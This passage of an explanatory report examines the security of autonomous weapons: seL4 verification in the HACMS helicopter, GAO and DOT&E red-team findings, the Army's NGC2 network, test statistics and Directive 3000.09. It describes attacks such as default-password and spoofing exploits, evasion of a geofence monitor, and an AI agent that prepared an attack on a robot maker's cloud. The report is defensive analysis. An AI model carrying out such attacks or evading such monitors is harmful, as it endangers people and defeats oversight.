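This proves the result for only one step, so the camera could still gain new rights in one step and exploit them in the next. Another theorem, called authority confinement, rules this out by showing that no program ever gains more rights than the policy predicts. If the system starts in a state that fits the policy, it still fits after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

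The argument so far concerns an abstract specification of the kernel, but an attacker faces the running code. The seL4 team therefore also proved that the code can do nothing that the specification does not allow. If *B* stands for the set of possible behaviours, then

*B*(machine code) ⊆ *B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(specification)

Every behaviour in the largest set respects integrity, so every behaviour in the smallest does too. Without the link to machine code, the proof would not cover any errors the compiler introduced when translating C into instructions for the processor. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step.

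The policy does allow the camera program to send messages. The control program has to treat them as untrusted and check them, because a compromised camera can still send false information.

### What the proof assumes and leaves out

The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The processor and memory behave as the model describes. HACMS assumed correct hardware, so a faulty chip or one that a supplier has tampered with could break the isolation.
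- The system starts correctly. When the kernel was first finished, its 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code had no proof. The team later verified a model of the program that sets up the partitions, but not its actual code.
- The policy is right. If an engineer mistakenly lets the camera write to the control program's memory, the kernel will enforce that mistake.
- The encryption is sound and the keys are secret. The aircraft accepts any command from an authorised user, including an order to crash, so an enemy with stolen credentials can give the same orders.

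Verified software can still have errors in the parts its proof does not cover. Fisher and colleagues describe tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. The computer scientist John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in various compilers, including a few in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part its developers had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Tests using about six years of processor time found no errors in the verified core, although every other compiler tested had errors in the corresponding part.

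The helicopter's flight computer also ran an unverified commercial operating system, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the overall security argument for the aircraft was still informal. The proof also excludes timing channels, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take.

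Isolation does not prevent jamming or ensure that sensor data is true. The helicopter's engineers could treat its camera as untrusted, but an autonomous weapon needs its camera to find targets, so it cannot ignore what the camera software reports. An enemy in control of that software could report a bus as a tank through the permitted channel, and the weapon might attack the bus without any program writing to forbidden memory. A painted pattern that causes intact software to make the same mistake could have the same result.

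HACMS partly addressed this by adding a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. A weapon with such a monitor could still attack the wrong object inside the area, but it could not fly off to another town. However, the monitor relies on the aircraft's reported position. If that position comes from satellite signals, a spoofer could move the aircraft out of the area while the monitor worked as specified. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that threaten drones protected only by the HACMS approach or only by software that monitors their behaviour in flight.

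### The cost of a proof

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the group that developed seL4, counts the work when the team first completed the proof in 2009. Fisher and colleagues give later figures, after the team had added features and further proofs:

| | Trustworthy Systems, for 2009 | Fisher and colleagues, in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, 7,500 of them verified | About 10,000 lines |
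| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 480,000 lines |
| Work | About 25 person-years in total | 2 person-years for the kernel, 11 for the proof and 9 for tools and methods |

The 2009 proof took about 27 lines for each verified line of C. The team estimated that it could repeat the project in less than 10 person-years because it would not have to invent the tools again. It also cited a rule of thumb that a demanding conventional security certification costs $1,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million and given less assurance than the proof.

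The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification. Testing had found only 16, though the team had done little of it before the proof began. The total comes to about 18 bugs per 1,000 lines, near the bottom of the industry range of 15 to 50 that Scharre cites. Specialists wrote the kernel, a small program, and their first version still had a fairly ordinary number of errors for its size.

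At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, verifying the helicopter's original 107,000 lines would take about 118 person-years, and verifying the F-35's 20 million lines would take 22,000. These estimates are rough because effort does not necessarily grow in proportion to the amount of code, and seL4 was unusually hard to verify. The effort required explains why HACMS proved the strongest properties only for small, critical components and isolated the rest. Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding, so the method did not require a team of proof specialists for every aircraft.

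Verified code also takes more work to maintain, because a change may invalidate part of its proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the seL4 team had kept its proof up to date through almost a decade of changes. A military that wants to patch a verified weapon quickly would need people who can update its proof.

### From research to ordinary engineering

DARPA has since tried to make these methods usable by ordinary developers. Its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme produced tools that generate components from specifications and isolate older code in partitions (Cofer, 2022). A later programme, PROVERS, aims to automate more of the proof work and fit it into normal software development, according to Collins Aerospace (2024).

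Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, notes that Congress passed a defence act directing the Pentagon to study the programme's methods. DARPA (2025) says that the tools have reached parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries. The third phase of HACMS included studies of networked weapons, ground robots and satellites, some of which produced only a report. None of this shows how many fielded weapons now run verified software.

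Commercial robots suggest that better methods do not spread by themselves. Mayoral-Vilches took apart the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, for the security company Alias Robotics and reported the results in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). He found that the manufacturer had encrypted the robot's configuration files in two layers, but the outer layer used the same key on every G1. TrackingPoint had made the same mistake a decade earlier, with more serious consequences, because the rifle's shared key let an attacker install software while the robot's removed only the outer layer of encryption. The inner layer depended on each robot's hardware, and Mayoral-Vilches could not break it.

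He also found that the robot sent data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its user. The messages he describes contained battery readings, joint positions and software status. The robot could also send sound and video, but those messages do not show that it did.

Some of the study's other claims are inconsistent. It credits the G1 with having no built-in secrets, despite the shared key. It also reports a data rate of 1.03 megabits per second to one server, which would total about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, but counts only 187 kilobytes sent in that time. The shared key is better evidence about commercial practice than the data rates. Mayoral-Vilches nevertheless gave the robot a B+ for security and judged it better than the industry average, which suggests that the average is poor.

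### Cheaper attacks and cheaper proofs

Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI agent on the robot, and the agent mapped the manufacturer's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. He presents this as a proof of concept. It shows that an AI system can do part of an attacker's work, but not how much time or skill this saves.

Any such saving would hurt the rifle more than the helicopter. Sandvik thought TrackingPoint had done "a pretty good job" partly because few people would spend a year looking for a way in. That protection weakens as the search takes less effort, although someone still has to open the scope. The six-week limit on the HACMS tests has the same weakness, because a faster attacker could examine much more code in that time. As long as its assumptions hold, the integrity theorem rules out any sequence of requests that would violate integrity, regardless of the attacker's speed or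 skill.

AI could also reduce the work of defence by writing proofs. Its mistakes matter less here than in ordinary programming, because a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. If AI cut the work tenfold (an invented figure), verifying the helicopter's original code would take about 12 person-years instead of 118, but verifying the F-35's code would still take 2,200.

People would still have to decide what to prove, because a checker can confirm that a program meets its specification but not that the specification describes a safe weapon. It is easy to specify precisely that the camera program never writes to a given part of memory, but hard to specify that the weapon attacks only military targets, because that depends on what is in front of the camera and on judgements that no one has reduced to a formula.

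## What testers found in US weapons from 2018 to 2026

Engineers can prove properties of a small kernel, but they have to test most of a weapon's software. The fullest public record of such tests comes from the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the Pentagon for Congress, and a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the trials of major weapons. The GAO findings cover weapons in general, from ships to radios, not autonomous weapons in particular. But an autonomous weapon may have the same weak passwords and unencrypted messages as other weapons, with fewer people watching when someone exploits them.

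### Red-team tests from 2012 to 2017

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that nearly all the major weapons programmes that went through operational testing (trials of a nearly finished weapon under realistic conditions) had vulnerabilities that could have stopped the weapon from carrying out its mission. Auditors read cybersecurity reports on selected weapons that the Pentagon had tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed testers and officials from nine acquisition programmes. The weapons were still in development, and GAO warns that their makers may have repaired some flaws before fielding. The report leaves out the weapons' names and other identifying details, so readers can't tell how common each kind of failure was.

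In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One system limited what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

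A test official told GAO that these times are a poor measure of security, because the difference between hours and days to break a password matters little to an enemy who has months. The times do show that the testers needed little skill. In some cases, just scanning a system, a basic first step in most attacks, shut parts of it down. Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access to it.

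Operators often didn't notice the testers' attacks. One test team went undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to interrupt its mission, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system detected the testers, but its warning was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. Some operators noticed an attack but could not stop it. In one test, they tried to block the testers, who easily found a way around.

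These results weaken the case for relying on a crew to notice that a weapon has been hacked, since the crews tested were often at their terminals when they missed the attack. Crews might do better with a drone that visibly turns towards the wrong target, but the tests GAO describes do not measure that.

Testers also found weaknesses that earlier tests had revealed. One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities, and the testers used the others to take control of the system. Officials said that they had identified a solution but that contractor error had kept it from being implemented. Vulnerabilities were also being found late before 2018. Defense Daily reports that DOT&E listed 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems in fiscal 2013, and that earlier testing could have caught about 90% of them.

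### Why officials discounted the results

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. They cited the security controls they had installed, such as access restrictions. Having such controls is weak evidence of security because, according to the test reports, testers routinely defeated badly configured ones.

Other officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers had received more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy doesn't face a tester's limits on time and money, and that the extra help lets a short test imitate a more capable attacker. The objection is relevant to estimating how likely an attack is, because a test that starts with the design documents does not show how hard it would be to steal them. But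 the vulnerability is still real, and an enemy who captures a weapon or recruits an insider could gain similar knowledge.

GAO concluded that the tests probably made the weapons look safer than they were, because they left out so much:

- Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks. External factors cut one short, leaving the team 41 hours with the system.
- Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find every vulnerability.
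- They mostly imitated attackers with basic to moderate skills, and generally did not attack specialised parts such as the industrial controllers that run a ship's engines.
- Counterfeit parts were outside the scope of the tests.
- Some networks were off limits. One weapon used its manufacturer's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack.
- Some weapons had not had a cybersecurity test at all.

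### Contracts that did not ask for security

Weapons reached these tests with basic flaws partly because the Pentagon had not always written cybersecurity requirements into its contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five programmes: a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the five contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. GAO could not assess whether the requirements in the other two were complete, because one set was classified and the other programme was adding requirements in phases.

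The Pentagon later added cybersecurity requirements to three contracts, but in two of them the requirements were only general statements that the system should follow Pentagon cybersecurity policies. Contractors told GAO that they often saw phrases such as "be cyber resilient", which did not specify what to design. Requirements for physical conditions were far more specific. One contract set separate limits for the vibration a system had to withstand in jet and propeller aircraft, and covered dust, sand and fungus.

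Vague requirements are also hard to enforce. In GAO's example, a vehicle required to reach 60 miles per hour fails if it reaches only 55, but nobody can measure whether a weapon is "cyber resilient" without an agreed test. The Pentagon warns in its guidance that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it", yet none of the contracts GAO reviewed explained at the time of award how the government would verify the cybersecurity requirements. The one contract with detailed requirements mostly listed controls the system had to contain rather than results it had to achieve, such as keeping out unauthorised users.

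Five programmes are too few to represent the whole Pentagon, and their contracts dated from 2015 and 2016, before the armed services had issued detailed guidance. GAO also found progress, since all five had carried out or planned cybersecurity tests during development and one had changed its design because of the results. But 14 of the 42 major programmes in GAO's wider 2020 review had not completed any cybersecurity assessment.

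### The test office's results and its staff cuts

DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio still caused critical disruptions to missions in fiscal 2023. This matters for weapons whose owners consider them safe because they have no internet connection. A year earlier, the office had reported in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to imitate attackers working for a hostile state.

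DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 12 systems for survivability, which covers resistance to cyberattacks as well as to physical and other threats. It rates 6 survivable, 2 partly survivable and 4 not survivable, with cyber vulnerabilities the main reason for the shortfalls. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated only 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable. The improvement to 50% may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30%, a group of twelve would contain at least six survivable systems about one time in eight.

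DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, much as in earlier years. Problems included forces receiving weapons before operational testing, differences between the tested and fielded versions, and networks that were off limits to cyber testers. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, the office lacked enough data to judge at least one aspect of performance.

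On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff had to follow more programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that these staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months.

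Some staff feared that the armed services could avoid certain tests by using a faster route for buying weapons, according to GAO. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes this route as a way to bypass the traditional acquisition process. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them.

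GAO documented an effect on the office's work, but nobody has yet measured any effect on the weapons. Defense News notes that the finding concerns a risk, not a confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with an undetected problem. The figures for fiscal 2025 can't show whether the weapons were affected, because the year ended only four months after the order. Later figures may also be hard to interpret, since a drop in reported flaws could mean that the weapons improved or that fewer people were looking for flaws.

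### The Army's prototype command network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It helps to direct weapons, though it is neither a weapon nor autonomous itself. Anduril, the drone and software company that leads its development, said soldiers had fired 26 live howitzer missions in a trial of the system. An intruder in such a network could, in principle, change a target's recorded location without gaining access to the weapon that attacks it.

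Anduril won a $100 million contract for the prototype in July 2025, with the data company Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memorandum about its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, describes the main findings:

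- Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security.
- One of those applications had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". He wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes him as seeing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. The missing controls are more informative than the vulnerability counts, because some of the 200 vulnerabilities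 in each application might have been harmless. Without a log, the Army would have struggled to find out whether anyone had exploited them.

Anduril replied that the memorandum was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already resolved the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but the criticism also covered other companies' applications and the way the whole system controlled access. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memorandum was part of a process for ranking and reducing vulnerabilities. According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, Garciga said the Army had resolved most problems within days or weeks but that one application still needed work.

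Security reviews are meant to find such flaws in prototypes, and the memorandum does not show that the Army would have fielded the system without fixing them. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that lawmakers were considering withholding half of the programme's funds until they had proof that the system worked. In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril and Palantir to provide the network's common data layer, its first major award beyond the prototype, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

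Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a different approach to security by August, when the network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Army officials said each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the system, and continued to be scanned afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

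If these accounts are accurate, the Army has addressed two of Chiulli's main complaints, the unassessed applications and the inability to see what was happening inside the system. But the accounts come from officials responsible for the network, and isolating one application does not show how many attacks the software misses. Axios also reports that the system has become easier to use. An earlier version made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, which might well have encouraged them to bypass the security.

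### What thirty clean trials can show

Suppose testers attack a finished weapon and fail every time. How much confidence this justifies depends partly on the number of attempts. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

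(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean trials | Upper bound from 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

After thirty trials without a successful attack, the data are still compatible with a success rate of one in ten. Lowering that upper bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials, far more than testers could carry out by hand in a few weeks.

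The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the weapon will face. Thirty attempts by one team with the same tools aren't independent, because if the team doesn't know how to exploit a flaw, it will miss that flaw every time. Trials in a laboratory with simulated networks, like one in GAO's 2018 study, also provide little evidence about attacks through the real networks.

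### An enemy does not attack at random

Even a perfect set of random trials answers a different question from the one that matters in war. Let *s*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds, and *w*(*a*) the chance that a random trial uses that attack. The trials estimate the average success rate,

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *w*(*a*)*s*(*a*)

but an enemy who has studied the weapon picks the attack with the highest success rate,

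max<sub>*a*</sub> *s*(*a*)

The average success rate across all possible attacks can be tiny even when the best attack works close to 100% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 possible attacks, of which five always work and the others never do. A random attack succeeds 0.05% of the time. The chance that every attack fails is 98.5% in 30 random trials, and still 22% in 3,000. An enemy with a captured drone could search for one of the five in private, then use it on every mission. The 3/*n* rule remains useful for accidents and unplanned interference, which aren't aimed at the weapon's weakest point.

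Like a real attacker, a good red team looks for the easiest way in rather than attacking at random. Its failure is therefore better evidence of security than a series of random trials, but it doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed. It shows only that a team with a given amount of skill, information and time did not find a way in. A test report should state all three, and a buyer should compare them with what a likely enemy has. A team's failure after 41 hours is little reassurance against an enemy with a year. The proofs in the HACMS helicopter avoided this problem for a few components by covering every possible request, under stated assumptions.

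A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one, because a single success proves that a vulnerability exists. GAO's examples are therefore strong evidence that the weapons involved were vulnerable, though they can't show how common each flaw was.

### Testing again after each change

A test that finds no flaws covers only the version that testers attacked, and NGC2's builders change their software constantly. Anduril manager Zach Kramer told Defense One that the company was rolling out the system and improving it rather than waiting for it to be perfect, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). An Army leader quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* considers moving too slowly a greater danger than moving too fast. Frequent updates can fix known flaws quickly, but each one can also introduce a new flaw.

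Suppose, with invented numbers, that every update has a 2% chance of introducing a flaw an enemy could use. After 50 updates without further testing, the chance that at least one has introduced such a flaw is about 64% (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). If testers examine every update and catch four-fifths of these flaws before release, the chance falls to about 18% (1 − 0.996<sup>50</sup>). Repeated testing greatly reduces the risk, but the remaining risk still grows with each update.

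The cheapest form of repeated testing is to run every attack that has worked before against each new version. GAO describes 19 unrepaired vulnerabilities that this would have revealed before a red team used them. Automatic scans can also find known kinds of faulty code. They are worse at finding new methods of attack, or minor flaws that an attacker can combine to take control, so people still need to attack the whole system from time to time. Even if the weapon's code stays the same, a new red team may know methods that did not exist when the last one tried.

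Officials from one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months because a change to one component could affect others. Dividing the software into isolated parts would help, because testers could focus on the part that changed and its connections to the rest.

In an autonomous weapon, retraining the recognition model also counts as a change, even if nobody edits the code. New training images can alter how the model responds to objects it previously identified correctly, so testers would have to repeat the earlier trials with decoys and printed patterns, as well as the attacks on the software.

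Testing also has to continue after fielding. In 2018 GAO found that the Pentagon had no permanent process for periodically checking the cybersecurity of weapons already in service. By May 2025 officials were developing "scorecards" to assess these weapons' cybersecurity (Breaking Defense, 2025). DOT&E's 2026 report still recommends collecting cyber data throughout a weapon's service life and assessing the suppliers and "software factories" that produce its updates.

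## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and its review before fielding

The Pentagon has a separate rule for autonomous weapons on what testing must show and who must approve a weapon before forces receive it. It issued this rule, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Because the directive is internal policy, not law, the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it without a vote in Congress.

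### Hacking as a cause of failure

The original text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines failure broadly. The causes it lists include enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as human error and coding mistakes. A drone that follows false satellite signals has therefore failed, even if every component works as designed. Developers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, so this definition obliges them to protect the weapon against attack.

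The 2012 text addressed failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack, or to loss of control to unauthorised parties. Designers had to include safety devices, information security and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make a weapon harder to open, study or alter. The more harm a hijacked weapon could do, the stronger these measures had to be.

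One rule dealt directly with jamming. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its communications link, it could attack only targets that an authorised person had already chosen. This is close to what Scharre calls a fail-safe setting.

### What changed in 2023

"The core of the directive remains unchanged," wrote Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article. The new text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the old definition of failure almost word for word. But several other changes affect security:

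| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works against adaptive adversaries | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does, when they take realistic countermeasures |
| Enemy action to guard against | Loss of control to unauthorised parties | Any interference by unauthorised parties |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
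| Lost communications | Explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No explicit rule |
| Software changes after the first operational tests | Regression test | "Appropriate" tests, partly at the direction of DOT&E |
| Waiver of the senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | Names no exception |

The change from "control" to "interference" widens the duty. An enemy can interfere with a drone without controlling it, for example by jamming its receiver or printing a pattern on a truck. The 2012 text covered such attacks only if they could lead to an unintended engagement. The new version also requires designers to make AI resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" and to use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Auditing would help the staff look for poisoned training data.

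"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure", but it is closer to what testing can provide. Neither version gives a figure for how much confidence is enough. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts that do not use AI. Without those, a programme manager faces the same problem as the contractors GAO found trying to design something "cyber resilient".

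Dropping the 2012 rule on lost communications had a limited effect. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jamming cuts its link has such a mode, so it normally needs senior approval. A design that broke the rule also needed senior approval under the 2012 text.

However, engineers lost a plain instruction and must now rely on a more general one, which requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits to end the engagement or request further input from an operator. A drone without a working link can't request input, so it has to end the engagement. But this depends on the weapon detecting that it has left its limits, which a spoofed drone may be unable to do.

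The testing requirements apply no matter how the Pentagon buys the weapon. Developers must verify and validate both hardware and software, repeat cyber tests as the design develops, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly.

After the first operational tests, any change requires further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The 2012 text required a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. The new wording allows lighter tests for minor patches. It also gives DOT&E, which lost staff in 2025, more say over how much retesting a weapon needs.

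### The two approvals

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, which for most weapons begins after the preliminary design review. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group advises the officials, and its members include staff from the test office, the legal staff and the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the group as a 2023 addition.

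Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people;
- autonomous weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, on the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

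These weapons still have to meet the directive's requirements on testing and cybersecurity. The exemptions for defensive weapons rely heavily on the supervisor, who is supposed to be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. But the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system without question, and operators in GAO's tests often failed to notice that someone had broken in. Supervision is therefore a doubtful reason to scrutinize a weapon less when an enemy may hack it.

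In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The 2023 version drops the 2012 version's statement that a waiver could not cover the legal review. However, the waiver applies only to the senior review and its criteria, not to the testing rules or to the legal reviews that another part of the directive requires the armed services to carry out. On paper, a weapon that skipped the senior review would still need the same tests and hardening, but senior officials would not check that anyone had done the work. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

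A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell how long reviews take or how often they uncover a weakness.

### An imagined munition goes through the review

The Army might want 1,000 loitering munitions that navigate by satellite, keep a radio link to their crews and find armoured vehicles with a camera and a trained model. The crew sets a search area and a class of target. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The munition therefore selects its own targets and counts as autonomous. It is not exempt, because it attacks vehicles instead of defending a base or a ship.

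At the first approval there is little to test, so the three officials judge a design and a set of plans. The directive does not list the documents they need, but the developers could reasonably submit an analysis of every way an enemy could hack the munition, from its chip suppliers to its final dive. They would have to explain how the munition checks the origin of commands and updates, and what an enemy could learn from a captured one. If all 1,000 munitions shared one secret key, as the TrackingPoint rifles did, the officials would have good reason to send the design back. The developers also need to specify what the munition does if it loses its link or its satellite signals.

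Test plans have to match the consequences of unauthorised interference. If 1,000 munitions run the same software, the consequence is the loss or misuse of the whole fleet. That risk would justify a long test attack by a skilled red team that has the source code and a working munition.

During development, the team would collect results from different kinds of attack. Spoofing tests would include both a slow drift in position and a sudden jump. Tests of the recognition model would use clean images as well as decoys and printed patterns, seen at the heights and angles of a real dive. Software records also matter. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or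 safety, and the project must keep a record of the models and significant datasets it used. That record would help investigators trace a poisoned dataset but would not prevent the poisoning.

At the second approval, the officials have to verify that the protections exist and that testers have assessed the munition under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". A useful file would describe each red team's resources and state which of the flaws it found the developers had fixed. The development team also has to demonstrate that it can reprogram the munition fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement makes the munition harder to secure, because an enemy may try to use the same quick route for updates. The developers would need to show that genuine updates reach the fleet quickly and that the munition rejects forged ones.

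The directive also requires a monitoring regime before fielding. A single-use weapon is difficult to monitor because it destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. The Army would have to learn from data sent during flight, munitions that failed to explode, and unexplained misses. If the link is down for most of the mission, there may be little flight data.

Suppose that, a year later, the enemy finds a new way to spoof the munition. If the Army modifies it, both approvals may be necessary again. The directive requires them when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. A routine patch would not normally require new approvals. If the Army leaves the munition alone, the directive's wording does not require the senior officials to approve it again, although monitoring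 may lead to more tests. A programme that fears delay therefore has some reason to put off a major repair, even though the unmodified munition is more vulnerable.

### The directive's status at the end of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine unannounced in April. Congress should know sooner than the public, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon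 to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the memorandum as a whole and says that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

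The memorandum does, however, add security tasks. It gave officials 120 days to prepare baseline security practices for AI and standard methods for testing it. It also requires that all AI the national security agencies adopt be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone with no receiver would be unlikely to meet that definition after launch, unless the Pentagon decides that no correction is needed in flight.

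Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The current text excludes systems that are not weapons, so an intruder in a command network such as NGC2 could misdirect a weapon that had passed every review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) also calls for updating the definitions, though not for rewriting them completely.

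The Pentagon's wider AI policy favours speed. In January 2026 the Pentagon declared that it would become an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. However, Directive 3000.09 has never required a human in the loop, only designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

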